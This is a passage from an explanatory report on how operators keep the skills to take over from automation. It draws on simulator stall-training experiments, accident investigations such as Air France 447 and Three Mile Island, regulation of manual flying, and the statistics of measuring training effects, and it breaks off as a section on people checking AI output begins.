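The groups did differ in their sense of time pressure and in how sharply they lowered the nose. On a scale from 0 to 100, the dynamic group's sense of time pressure rose from 46.5 in an announced stall before training to 66.3 in the surprise stall, while the freeze group's barely changed, from 51.5 to 52.8. Pilots who had chosen the pace of every practice stall may have felt more hurried when the gust set the pace. Lowering the nose during recovery reduced the sensation of weight to an average of 50% of normal in the dynamic group and 39% in the freeze group. The researchers could not say which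 was better, because a gentle recovery might reflect either good control or hesitation.

Pilots in the dynamic group seemed better at telling stalls from other situations in a separate recognition test, although the overall difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.072). The difference was clearest when the aircraft was shaking because it was flying too fast, which four pilots in the freeze group and none in the dynamic group mistook for a stall. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11, Fisher's exact test), and this was only one of six situations. The researchers measured many outcomes without correcting for the number of comparisons, and they call their study exploratory.

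Both groups improved when they repeated the announced stall. On average, they lost 2,842 feet of height instead of 3,232 and recovered in 35.6 seconds instead of 40.0. The experiment had no untrained group, so some of that improvement may come from having flown the test before. The researchers advise airlines to combine both methods by adding surprise to the exercises in which pilots must recover at once. The experiment did not test this combination, but its results give little reason to worry about letting pilots experience a developing stall.

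### Changing the hour or adding another

The Delft result suggests that an airline may gain more by redesigning its existing simulator sessions than by adding to them. Suppose an airline has 1,000 pilots and simulator time costs $500 per pilot per hour. Two more hours a year for each pilot would cost $1 million, while varied scenarios and extra preparation for instructors might cost $200,000. The additional hours would then have to raise the chance of recovery five times as much as the redesign to be equally good value. These figures are invented, but they show why a manager should not assume that every hour of training is equally valuable.

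Varied training may still require more hours. Pilots take longer to work through a fault when nobody has told them what it is, as the varied group did during practice, so a session may cover fewer failures. The Berlin experiments and the airspeed test in Delft both suggest that learning is fairly specific. If so, an airline would need varied practice for each family of failures. It would also have to replace its scenarios as pilots told colleagues about them. None of the simulator experiments compared one hour of varied practice with two hours of predictable practice, so the best balance between content and hours is unknown.

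Better engineering could sometimes solve the same problem. The 747 pilots responded well when they knew which emergency they faced, so an alert that correctly names the fault might remove much of the need to practice recognizing it. Automation that held the aircraft steady for a minute after a failure would give a startled crew time to think. But both remedies require the system to have enough information about its own condition. If all of an aircraft's airspeed sensors freeze, the automation may be unable to identify which reading is wrong, and a mistaken alert would encourage commission errors. Varied training is therefore most useful for failures that the automation cannot identify reliably.

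### Later, stranger and real failures

The Delft and TNO pilots took their tests in the same session as their training, so nobody knows whether the benefits would have lasted until a refresher six months later. Gillen also called for research over longer intervals. If a habit of diagnosis fades within weeks, an airline would have to repeat varied training often.

Experimenters also have to design the failures they use. The researchers knew the solution to the Delft test, and it depended on principles both groups had practised. A failure nobody has imagined may have no such solution, or solving it may require knowledge that no trainer thought to teach. Hancock and colleagues concluded that the literature on unexpected events does not allow a formal meta-analysis, which would combine the results of separate experiments into one estimate. They also looked at real flights in which crews coped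 well. These cases can suggest what behaviour to teach, but they leave out crews who behaved the same way and failed.

Finally, a simulator only approximates an emergency in the air. Pilots who volunteer for an experiment know that something will probably go wrong and that they cannot be hurt. Landman and colleagues thought that their surprise stall produced less surprise and stress than a real one would. To measure transfer directly, researchers would have to train people in a simulator and test them in an aircraft, which is expensive and sometimes dangerous. Rogers, Boquet and colleagues (2009) set out to do this with a light aircraft in *An Experiment to Evaluate Transfer of Low-Cost Simulator-Based Upset-Recovery Training*. No earlier research had shown that simulator practice in recovering from extreme attitudes helps in real flight.

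In *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation* (2026), 11 of 13 pilots said that training had helped them recognise in flight when they had lost track of the aircraft's position or motion. But pilots cannot easily judge how they would have coped without the training, and they may be unaware of times when they failed to recognise that they were disoriented.

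## What accident investigations say about training

Accident investigators study cases in which operators took over from automation in real danger rather than in an experiment. They can often reconstruct what the automation did, how the operators responded and what the operators had practised beforehand. But they cannot rerun the event with better-trained operators to measure the effect of training, so a finding that training was deficient is a judgement about causes.

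A finding about training in an accident report can mean different things. Operators may have had too little training, so that more hours of the same kind would have helped. They may have had the wrong training, in which case more hours of it would have made no difference or even done harm. Or the design may have left even a trained person no chance of preventing the accident. Investigators often report several of these problems in one accident, although fixing each would require spending money on different things.

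### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a backup mode that lacks the usual protection against stalling. The captain was on a rest break and two co-pilots were at the controls, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency.

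The co-pilot who was flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and did not recognise the stall either. Less than three minutes later the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

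The original fault, an incorrect airspeed reading on the captain's display, lasted 29 seconds. A simulation of the first minute suggests that if the co-pilot had left the controls alone, the aircraft would have rolled gradually but hardly changed altitude.

Both co-pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months, so lack of recent practice does not explain the accident well. But they knew the scenario in advance, and in the exercise the instruments disagreed without setting off any warnings. On the real flight, the crew faced a rapid series of warnings and messages, none of which identified the problem. Like the Boeing 747 pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested, they faced an emergency they had trained for, but it appeared differently than it had in training.

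The crew's stall training had a similar weakness. They had practised at about 10,000 feet, in exercises where they expected the warning and had prepared their response. A wing flies much closer to its stalling angle at cruising altitude, and neither co-pilot had practised manual flying or the airspeed procedure there. BEA found that recurrent training did not cover stalls. The crew therefore had the wrong training for unreliable airspeed and too little training for a stall.

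The aircraft's design made recovery harder. The flight computers detected that the airspeeds were inconsistent, but they reported only the consequences, such as the disconnected autopilot. The flight director disappeared and reappeared several times, and at one point its bars indicated that the pilot should raise the nose when he needed to lower it. The stall warning also stopped whenever the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected their other readings as invalid. Lowering the nose restored the readings and restarted the warning, and at least twice the co-pilot responded by raising the nose, which stopped the warning again. Training could have covered this behavior only if someone had anticipated it.

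BEA's final report made 25 new recommendations. Eight concerned pilot training, instructors or simulators, and five concerned cockpit displays and warnings. The investigators wanted training exercises to include surprise, and they had already asked for regular practice in recovering from stalls at high altitude. They also wanted regulators to consider an indicator showing the angle at which the wing meets the air.

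Better sensors might have removed the need for the pilots to take over. Air France first fitted a newer model of airspeed probe to an aircraft on 30 May, two days before the crash. However, European regulators later allowed only one of the newer probes on each aircraft, alongside two from another manufacturer, so an earlier replacement might not have been enough.

### Training that did not fit the emergency

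Four months before the Air France accident, a Colgan Air turboprop slowed too much while approaching Buffalo, New York. The FAA's *Bombardier DHC-8-400* describes how one safety device shook the control column to warn of a stall and another pushed the column forward to lower the nose. The captain overrode both and pulled the column fully back. The crash killed all 49 people on board and one person on the ground.

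Colgan's pilots had practised recovering from an approaching stall while losing as little height as possible. That standard does not suit a fully developed stall, because pilots must lose height to recover from one. According to slides from the NTSB, the US safety board that investigated the crash, the training met normal industry standards but did not include surprise or autopilot disconnection. The board wanted simulators to reproduce full stalls realistically and instructors to demonstrate the device that pushes the control column forward.

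The investigators found the captain's actions inconsistent with his training and consistent with startle and confusion, according to Defense Daily's *Crew Errors Led to Fatal Colgan Air Crash*. They did not conclude that he pulled back because his training had taught him to protect his height. They also thought it unlikely that he was deliberately trying to recover from a tailplane stall, which calls for a different response. FlightGlobal reported Colgan's argument that a simulator test showed its training would have been adequate if the crew had followed it. The airline had an interest in that conclusion, but the board's finding that the captain did not act as trained partly supports it.

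Stall training was also a smaller part of the official explanation than people tend to remember. Plane & Pilot lists the captain's response as the probable cause, with four contributing factors: the crew's failure to monitor airspeed, their breach of the rule against unnecessary conversation, the captain's management of the flight, and Colgan's procedures for choosing an approach speed in icing conditions. Criticism of stall training was one of 46 findings.

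Some of the other findings suggest different remedies. FAA's *Colgan Findings* (2022) reports the board's conclusion that the airline had not used all the available information about the pilots' qualifications and past performance. NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010) discusses the captain's earlier training problems and the need for remedial training. An airline that acted on these findings would give extra help to its weaker pilots, which may cost less than adding training hours for everyone.

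At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, training seems to have led operators to take the wrong action. A valve stuck open and the reactor began losing cooling water. Emergency pumps started up to replace it. The operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system, and that level was rising even though the reactor was losing water. They had learned not to let the tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the reactor core melted.

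*TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, an article on the Atomic Insights blog, argues that operators cut the flow because their training and procedures called for it given the symptoms they saw. The article is an opinion piece, but the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* also found that deficient training had left the operators unprepared, and that their actions turned what should have been a minor incident into a serious accident. The commission also blamed unclear procedures and equipment failures that helped hide the plant's true condition.

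More drilling in the same rule would probably have made the operators cut the water sooner. They did not understand why the level in the tank could rise while the reactor was emptying, and a plant manager who measured training only in hours would not have noticed this. Such understanding is closer to the working knowledge that Bainbridge wanted operators to have than to a memorised response.

### Too little training

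The clearest evidence of reduced training comes from BP's Texas City refinery. On 23 March 2005, operators were restarting a unit that processes petrol components. Contrary to the start-up procedure, they kept a drain valve closed for more than three hours while liquid filled a tall tower. A faulty instrument showed the level falling when it was rising. The liquid overflowed into a drum and shot out of a stack, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

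A start-up, unlike a takeover, is planned, but it is rare and hazardous, and operators get little practice at it in normal work. In *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the US Chemical Safety Board found that the BP refinery had cut its central training staff from 28 people to eight, and that operators had no simulator for practising start-ups and other abnormal situations. According to EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy*, the cuts followed a 1999 order to reduce fixed spending by 25% across BP's refineries, and managers proposed another 25% reduction for 2005.

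These cuts affected much more than training. The refinery had combined control rooms and left one person at the control board instead of two, although a hazard review had recommended two for every start-up. No supervisor with experience of the unit was present. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* (2007) reports that by the day of the explosion, operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row, and that investigators concluded fatigue contributed to the error with the valve. An hour in a simulator would have done little for operators too tired to use what they had learned.

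The explosion supports the claim that cutting training can be dangerous, but it cannot be used to estimate how dangerous. The investigators documented that the training department had shrunk before the disaster, but they could not observe what the same tired crew would have done with the same faulty instrument after better training. Their recommendations reflected this mix of causes, and one was to require companies to assess how budget cuts, mergers and reorganisations affect safety.

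In one case from military air defence, automation itself may have encouraged people to cut training. The US Army's Patriot system uses radar to detect and identify targets, and computers to manage missile launches against them. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the system's manufacturer describes a human override. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18.

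Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with long experience of the system, argues that the Army had treated automation as a reason to train crews less. Crews still had to decide whether the computers had identified a target correctly, although less training may have seemed sensible because the computers had taken over much of the visible work. A crew that does not understand the radar picture or the system's weaknesses can only accept the computers' identification. In a passage quoted by Breaking Defense, Hawley calls an automated system with such a crew "a de facto fully automated system".

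His argument concerns judgement as well as lost practice. An operator who takes over from a failed autopilot needs to fly the aircraft, whereas a Patriot crew needs the judgement to reject a wrong answer from a system that is still running. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* recounts that the general in charge of air defence artillery was worried by "unwarranted trust in automation" and asked the laboratory to investigate in 2004. The laboratory's team recommended changes to command and control as well as to training.

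But Hawley sees training as only part of the answer. In *Controlling armed robots*, he describes the core problem as brittleness, meaning the automation could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, and he treats inadequate training as something that made it worse. He also notes that after 25 years of experience the Army was slowly moving away from using Patriot in fully automatic mode. This change leaves more decisions to crews, so it will probably work only if they have the expertise and enough time to make them.

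There were too few engagements to estimate reliably how often such a crew would fail. Two of the 11 Patriot launches (18%) hit friendly aircraft, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. These figures also leave out any occasions on which crews correctly stopped the system from firing, which would be the main achievement of a better-trained crew.

### A recovery that training could not make painless

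Qantas flight 72, another Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 when one of its three air data units began sending false readings and the autopilot disconnected. About two minutes later, false readings of the wing's angle to the air caused the flight control computers to pitch the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but the movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling, according to FlightGlobal. A second, milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later.

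At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured, but none of the 315 people on board died. The pilots returned the aircraft to level flight and diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) judged the crew's response timely and appropriate.

Training the pilots for this fault would have made little sense. The investigators knew of no other case in more than 28 million flying hours on the A330 and the similar A340. A pilot who flies 900 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 27,000 hours, so at that rate about one pilot in a thousand would encounter the fault in a career. The crew instead relied on skills useful in many emergencies, such as controlling the aircraft by hand and deciding when to land.

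No amount of skill could have prevented the first injuries, because people were hitting the ceiling before a pilot could react. Airbus redesigned how the computers process the readings, and the investigators were confident that the same type of accident would not happen again. The fault needed an engineering fix, as did the software in the Boeing 737 MAX. The pilots' fallback skill was valuable because nobody had found the fault in time.

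The recovery does not show how much of that skill came from recurrent training. It could also have come from earlier flying careers, ordinary flights or the crew's ability to stay calm. Whether they are studying one success or one failure, investigators have no comparable crew with different training.

### What the successful takeovers reveal

For comparison, the Air France investigators at BEA studied 13 earlier incidents in which an A330 or A340 lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. The autopilot disconnected in all of them, yet every aircraft stayed within its safe limits. Apart from some deliberate descents, the crews kept their altitude within about 1,000 feet.

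The investigators found no sign that any of the 13 crews had carried out even the steps of the official unreliable-airspeed procedure that they were supposed to know from memory, and four crews had not recognised the problem as unreliable airspeed. The failure of Air France 447's crew to connect the symptoms with this procedure is on the list of events that led to the accident. But the 13 other crews survived, apparently without using the procedure, so the crash alone does not show that more practice of it would have saved the aircraft.

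In another incident, on a flight by the Brazilian airline TAM in 2003, the crew made more violent movements. Both pilots pulled the nose up after the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the control would go. The stall warning sounded several times, but the crew responded by pushing the nose down strongly, and altitude varied by less than 600 feet. Pulling up at first was therefore not always fatal. The comparison suggests that the response to the stall warning was more important, although it covers only two flights.

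Successful takeovers can also hide a weakness. Airbus, Air France and the regulators knew about the earlier airspeed failures and had studied ways to stop the probes from icing up. But they considered the remaining risk under control because the flights had ended safely and a procedure existed. They did not notice that crews were not using it. Thirteen safe outcomes are weak evidence of safety, because even if the incidents were a random sample, the true chance of losing control could be as high as about one in five.

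The 13 incidents were not a random sample, because investigators left out several others that lacked adequate records. Even in these 13, the recorders had not always captured the stall warning or all the airspeeds. Crews' written reports did not always reveal how serious an event had been, and cockpit voice recordings were often missing. By contrast, after Air France 447 crashed, investigators spent nearly two years searching the ocean floor for its recorders. The Qantas flight has a detailed report partly because so many people were hurt.

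### Why accident reports cannot measure the value of training

Accident reports leave out the failures that crews handled successfully, and counting those can reverse the apparent effect of training. In an invented example, investigators examine 30 accidents that followed automation failures and find that in 20 of them the crew had not taken a particular course. Assume that every crew faced the same number of failures. If half of all crews had not taken the course, then untrained crews crashed twice as often as trained ones. But if 80% had not taken it, the same 30 reports would mean that untrained crews crashed half as often as trained ones, and the course would look harmful.

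Knowing how many crews had taken the course would still not be enough to judge its effect. An airline might send its weakest pilots on extra training, which would make the training look less effective than it is. Training might also look more effective than it is if the airlines that provide the most also maintain their aircraft better. An accident report can suggest how missing training contributed to a crash, for example when the crew had never practised a stall at high altitude. Measuring the size of the effect would take a controlled experiment or a careful comparison across many crews.

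Knowing how an event ended also makes the missing lesson seem more obvious than it was, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. Anyone who reads about Air France 447 today knows that the airspeed probes froze, the co-pilot pulled up and the crew did not recognise the stall. Before the accident, this was one of many possible failures that an airline could have used its limited simulator time to teach. If an airline had 200 equally plausible failures to teach and could cover ten a year, each pilot would practise any one of them once every 20 years.

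Three Mile Island raises the same difficulty in judging a regulator. In *Three Mile Island* (1980), GAO, the US government's audit office, reviewed eight investigations of the accident and found that most attributed it to a combination of equipment, training, design and procedures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had known about many of these deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important. The regulator may have been careless, or the important deficiencies may have been hard to pick out from a long list, whereas an investigator who starts from the accident sees only the ones that led to it.

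Some criticism made in hindsight is fair. BP's managers did not need to foresee the exact sequence of events at Texas City to know that start-ups are hazardous, that staff were exhausted and that nobody had investigated earlier abnormal start-ups. A reasonable test is whether the people in charge had evidence of a weakness beforehand and could have corrected it at an acceptable cost. The Air France case is harder to judge, because the earlier incidents contained such evidence, but finding it required looking at how crews behaved on flights that landed safely.

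The BEA recommended that regulators require this kind of analysis. It also pointed out that aircraft certification assumes crews have followed an appropriate training programme, although no method exists for checking whether a programme is appropriate. Routine flight data could help provide one if airlines recorded every time a pilot took over from the automation, including the uneventful cases, and linked those records to what each pilot had practised and when.

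## What industries require and what their safety records show

Regulators in aviation, nuclear power and electricity supply all expect operators to keep skills they seldom use in normal work. Some recommend practice and leave the amount to employers, while others set a minimum. Accident records may not show which approach works better, because the accidents that training is meant to prevent are now so rare that even a halving of the rate could take many years to confirm.

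### Encouraging pilots to fly by hand

After an analysis of normal flights, incidents and accidents found an increase in manual handling errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013). The agency warned that continuous use of the autopilot could make pilots slower to recover an aircraft from trouble. It at first encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in training and on ordinary flights when the workload was low. It also noted that some pilots get little practice because they fly in enlarged crews, where extra pilots share the work.

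In 2016, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could not tell whether pilots were flying by hand more often. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, describes an audit of nine airlines chosen at random from 81. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots use automation 90% of the time but had no industry-wide data to check the figure. Only two of the nine airlines analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. None of the initial simulator programmes the auditors reviewed specified how long pilots should spend flying by hand.

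Two of the nine airlines discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One restricted it to "low-threat" environments, but its managers told the auditors that its pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them. Nine airlines are too few to show how common these policies were, since the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 60%. A regulator cannot tell whether its advice has had any effect unless someone counts how often pilots fly by hand.

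Pilots' regular evaluations did not fill this gap. A pilot who conducts them for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots turn on the autopilot as soon as they can, to reduce the chance of a mistake while being graded. The auditors asked the FAA to develop standards for judging whether pilots get enough opportunity to maintain manual skills. The agency agreed, but pointed to manoeuvres it had already added to the training rules. The auditors left the matter open because the FAA had not explained how it knew they were enough.

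Later guidance was more detailed but still did not specify how much practice pilots need. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) encouraged pilots to hand-fly whole departures and arrivals at least periodically, and perhaps sometimes the entire flight. Airlines were to let pilots practise with different combinations of automation, including with the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight director all off. The agency advised against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supported them.

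It is reasonable to object to quotas, because the studies of airline pilots link recent practice to precision without identifying how much practice is enough. But without a number, an airline whose pilots fly by hand for only the last few minutes before landing can claim to follow the advice.

The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) repeats the advice on quotas but comes close to setting a minimum standard of performance. Although not binding, it states that pilots must be able to fly by hand at any time, even for an entire flight, whatever automation the aircraft has. It also notes that pilots may know the usual hand-flown exercises too well for these to reveal their underlying skill, and suggests adding unexpected ones, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the flight director or automatic thrust.

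European regulators are more cautious about practice on passenger flights. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), encourages manual flying on ordinary flights where feasible, but only after a careful assessment of the conditions. According to the bulletin, some European airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA did not consider the safety concern serious enough for a mandatory directive.

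Practicing manual flying on ordinary flights can carry a risk. *Lost Skills* (Pierobon, 2021) cites a training manager who notes that some airlines may restrict manual flying because their own records include incidents attributed to it. Simulators avoid that risk but cannot reproduce everything that happens on a real approach.

### What pilots and airlines report

A 2019 survey suggests that many pilots face restrictions on manual flying. It had 5,650 respondents and informed the *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* from IATA, the airlines' trade association, according to APS Training's *Reduced Flying and Rusty Skills*. Only 36% said their airline's policy supported manual flying without restrictions, AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency* reports. In the same survey, 92% wanted training to put more emphasis on unexpected changes between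 automatic and manual flight.

With so many respondents, the margin of sampling error on the 36% is little more than one percentage point. The error could be larger if pilots who felt strongly about manual flying were more likely to answer.

Pilots should know what their airline allows, so their survey answers are useful evidence about restrictions. They are less reliable judges of their own skill. In Gillen's simulator study, 80% of the pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, yet their average grades fell below the licence standard. A survey also cannot establish that the training requested by pilots would prevent accidents, because few of them will ever face the emergency it covers.

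Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports a smaller survey of training managers and chief pilots at 23 airlines (22 elsewhere in the article). About 30% admitted they had limited knowledge of their pilots' manual flying skills. Even if the airlines were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from 13% to 53%. Most respondents favoured practice on ordinary flights, but they disagreed about whether any of it should be compulsory.

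All the European airlines that responded said they trained pilots in manual flying both in simulators and on ordinary flights. EASA had reported six months earlier that some European airlines required full automation except at take-off and landing, which is hard to reconcile with these answers. The airlines that responded may have been unusually keen on manual flying, or some may have counted routine landings as practice.

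The comments help explain why encouragement may fail. Respondents said that pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear that flight data monitoring, the routine analysis of recorded flights, will flag their deviations. EASA recommends this monitoring to track how manual flying affects precision, but an airline that punishes small deviations may discourage the practice that would reduce them. Respondents also said that less experienced pilots practise less than experienced ones.

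Recorded flights can also reveal problems that pilots may not report, because they show what pilots did rather than what they believed about their skill. Sunjoo Advani, who presented the survey, described a separate analysis of one airline outside Europe, where 25% to 30% of pilots began using the rudder heavily after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. The landings were not necessarily bad, and one airline cannot represent the industry.

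### Minimum practice and compulsory exercises

US airline pilots must also meet some binding requirements. According to Gan and Gan, they must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type in the previous 90 days to fly passengers. The long-haul captains tested by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues landed more than three times as often as this rule requires, yet a quarter of them exceeded the licence limits when flying on raw data. Meeting the minimum therefore does not guarantee that a pilot can fly accurately without automation.

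A larger change was compulsory training in upsets, in which an aircraft unintentionally departs from normal flight, for example by banking more than 45 degrees. The FAA adopted the requirement in *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013), more than four years after the Colgan and Air France crashes. According to FAA guidance, airlines had to begin the training by 12 March 2019. The guidance cites a study of 18 accidents and incidents in which crews lost awareness of the aircraft's attitude or energy.

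The current rule, eCFR's *Pilots*, requires each pilot to complete most of the exercises in an advanced simulator every 24 months. Pilots must fly slowly by hand, handle unreliable airspeed readings, and recover from upsets and full stalls. Every 36 months, they must also practise recovering from a bounced landing. The rule thus covers both emergencies the Air France crew faced in 2009, but it specifies manoeuvres in more detail than hours. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that minimum classroom instruction rose by two hours in initial training and 30 minutes in recurrent training.

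Whether two years is a suitable interval depends on how quickly the skills fade. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, assumes that the thinking skills needed for manual flight decline by about 30% in four months. At a constant rate of loss, pilots would fall below 80% of their original level after about 11 weeks and have only 12% left after two years. But Leonidov attributes the 30% to the Boeing 747 study by Casner and colleagues, who tested each pilot only once and so could not measure a rate of loss, which means the calculation is not good evidence that two years is too long.

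US rules require nuclear reactor operators to work a minimum number of shifts as well as pass tests. Gan and Gan explain that a licensed operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming the job. Every year, all licensed operators must also pass an operating test and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

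The shifts keep operators familiar with the plant, but 60 quiet hours in a control room give them little practice in handling an emergency. The annual exercises provide that practice. These requirements neither fall nor keep rising as reactors become more reliable, which fits the pattern expected under a performance floor.

The 40 supervised hours address the loss of skill after an absence, a problem that aviation guidance leaves partly to employers. The FAA recommends that airlines have a policy for restoring manual skill after short and long absences, but its guidance does not set a number of hours. A fixed number is easier to enforce, although some operators will need more supervision than others after the same absence.

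The rules for electricity grid operators put more emphasis on group exercises. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation requires control-room operators to train every year in restoring the grid after a blackout. Regional coordinators must also hold two restoration drills or simulations a year. Operators in charge of equipment whose overload could cause widespread failures must train for emergencies using a simulator or similar technology.

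Drills suit power restoration because several companies have to coordinate as they reconnect power stations and customers. Nobody can black out a region for practice, and many operators will never have to restore power after a real blackout. Requiring a minimum number of shifts would therefore do little to prepare them for one, though it might help with routine control.

### The loss-of-control record

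Upset training is meant to reduce loss of control in flight, in which an aircraft leaves its intended path and the crew does not regain control in time. Leonidov cites IATA figures for 30 such accidents worldwide from 2012 to 2016, before the training became compulsory in the United States. Of these, 27 were fatal, and 949 people died.

Leonidov also counts 73 loss-of-control events from 2010 to 2024, but this total combines the years before and after the US deadline. Subtracting the IATA figure would not give a rate for the later years, because Leonidov's total includes incidents as well as accidents and covers only passenger jets. In 41 of the 73 events (56%), the reports cited poor manual flying, slow recognition or wrong control inputs as contributing factors. These problems may need different training, and Leonidov acknowledges that it is hard to isolate the effect of fading manual skill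 on accident rates.

Yann Renier, IATA's head of training and licensing, told Pierobon that upset training had contributed to improvements in safety, along with efforts to raise awareness, but the article gives no accident rates to support this. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Pilot training review* (2017) lists the evaluation of training courses among the gaps in knowledge. It found many studies that identified a weakness in pilots' performance and recommended training to correct it, but few that described how to design or deliver that training.

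*Academic Upset Training*, a slide presentation with a timeline ending in 2019, reports eight known full stalls on US airline flights over seven years. Every crew recovered, and most of the stalls happened before the training became compulsory in 2019. But eight recoveries are too few to show that crews were well prepared, because the chance of failing to recover could still be as high as 31%.

The presentation also calculates how reliably pilots must recover from stalls. If full stalls happen once in 10 million flight hours, and the goal is no more than one unrecoverable stall in a billion hours, pilots can fail to recover from at most one stall in 100. To establish with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, analysts would need a record of about 300 stalls with no failures. At eight stalls every seven years, collecting that record would take about 260 years.

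This calculation is also an argument against Bainbridge's claim. If better automation made stalls ten times rarer, pilots could fail to recover from one in ten of them and still meet the same target. A regulator that limits only the overall accident rate can therefore accept less skill as automation improves.

### How many flights a comparison would need

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether upset training has halved the rate of loss-of-control accidents. Assume the original rate was one in 5 million flights and airlines make 30 million flights a year. These round figures give six accidents a year, the same as IATA's average for 2012 to 2016.

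If training has no effect, and the regulator compares equal numbers of flights before and after it begins, half of all the accidents should fall in the later period. If training halves the rate, only a third should. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the total number of accidents needed is approximately

[(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(1/3 × 2/3)) / (1/2 − 1/3)]²

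which comes to 68, with about 45 before the change and 23 after it. At one accident in 5 million flights, the regulator needs 225 million flights before the change and another 225 million after it. That is seven and a half years on each side. If training reduced the rate by only 20%, which could still save many lives, the comparison would need almost 60 years on each side.

A single country would need far longer. Suppose US airlines make 10 million flights a year and have one fatal loss-of-control accident every ten years. The 45 accidents needed for the period before the change alone would take 450 years to accumulate. Even with no accidents after the change, the regulator would need about 30 years of data to reject the old rate at the 5% level.

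With so few accidents, the choice of starting date can decide the result. Twin & Turbine recounts the crash of an Atlas Air Boeing 767 freighter near Houston on 23 February 2019. Upset training became compulsory 17 days later. If the crash had happened three weeks later, it would have counted as a failure of the new training in a simple comparison. But the pilots might not have taken the course by then, because the FAA gave pilots who were already qualified until 31 March 2020 to complete it.

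### Other changes at the same time

The pandemic began shortly before that extended deadline. International passenger demand in 2020 was 75.6% below its 2019 level, and IATA's *Safety Report 2020* warns that the fall in flights distorted the safety statistics. Calculating accidents per flight adjusts for the fall in flights, but not for pilots having gone months without flying. Manual handling was the leading factor among flight-crew errors in that year's accidents. A comparison of 2018 with 2020 would therefore measure the effects of the pandemic as well as any from training.

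Airlines were also replacing older aircraft with newer ones, many of which have flight envelope protection, which normally prevents a pilot's control inputs from taking the aircraft outside safe limits. If an airline did this while introducing upset training, its accident rate could fall even if the training achieved nothing. The 2013 rule also added other training, including in monitoring and runway safety, and required airlines to help pilots with performance problems. Even if researchers could measure the whole rule's effect, they would not know how much came from practising stalls.

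Regulators also tend to act after an unusually bad period, which can make any remedy look effective. If accidents averaged six a year, chance alone would produce ten or more in about one year out of 12. If a regulator introduced training after a year with ten accidents, the expected number for the next year would be six, a drop of 40%, even if the training had no effect.

Comparing airlines that started training at different times would avoid some of these problems. Researchers could check whether accident rates fell earlier at airlines that trained earlier, since all of them flew through the same pandemic. US airlines may have started at different times because the deadline came more than five years after the rule, but researchers would need to know when each airline began. They would also have to account for the possibility that the airlines that trained early were already safer.

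Researchers could also study events that are more common than accidents. The *Academic Upset Training* slides put stall warnings at about one per 100,000 flight hours, 100 times the rate of full stalls. At those rates, an airline group would record about 45 warnings in 4.5 million flight hours, but would need 450 million hours to record as many stalls. A fall in warnings would suggest that crews were avoiding stalls, but not that they had become better at recovering from them. To study recovery, analysts would need to record how quickly pilots lowered the nose after a warning and link this to their training. The data would have to come from the same flight data monitoring that some pilots fear, so airlines would need to assure pilots that it would not be used to punish them.

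## Studies of people who check AI output

When an autopilot disconnects, an alarm alerts the pilots to take over. An AI system that overlooks a tumour or writes faulty code usually gives no such signal, and its wrong answers look much like its right ones. People who check its output need to be able to find errors while the system seems to be working, and to do the task without it. Research on both abilities is recent, and most of it comes from medicine and programming.

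### Endoscopists working without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Detection software marks possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

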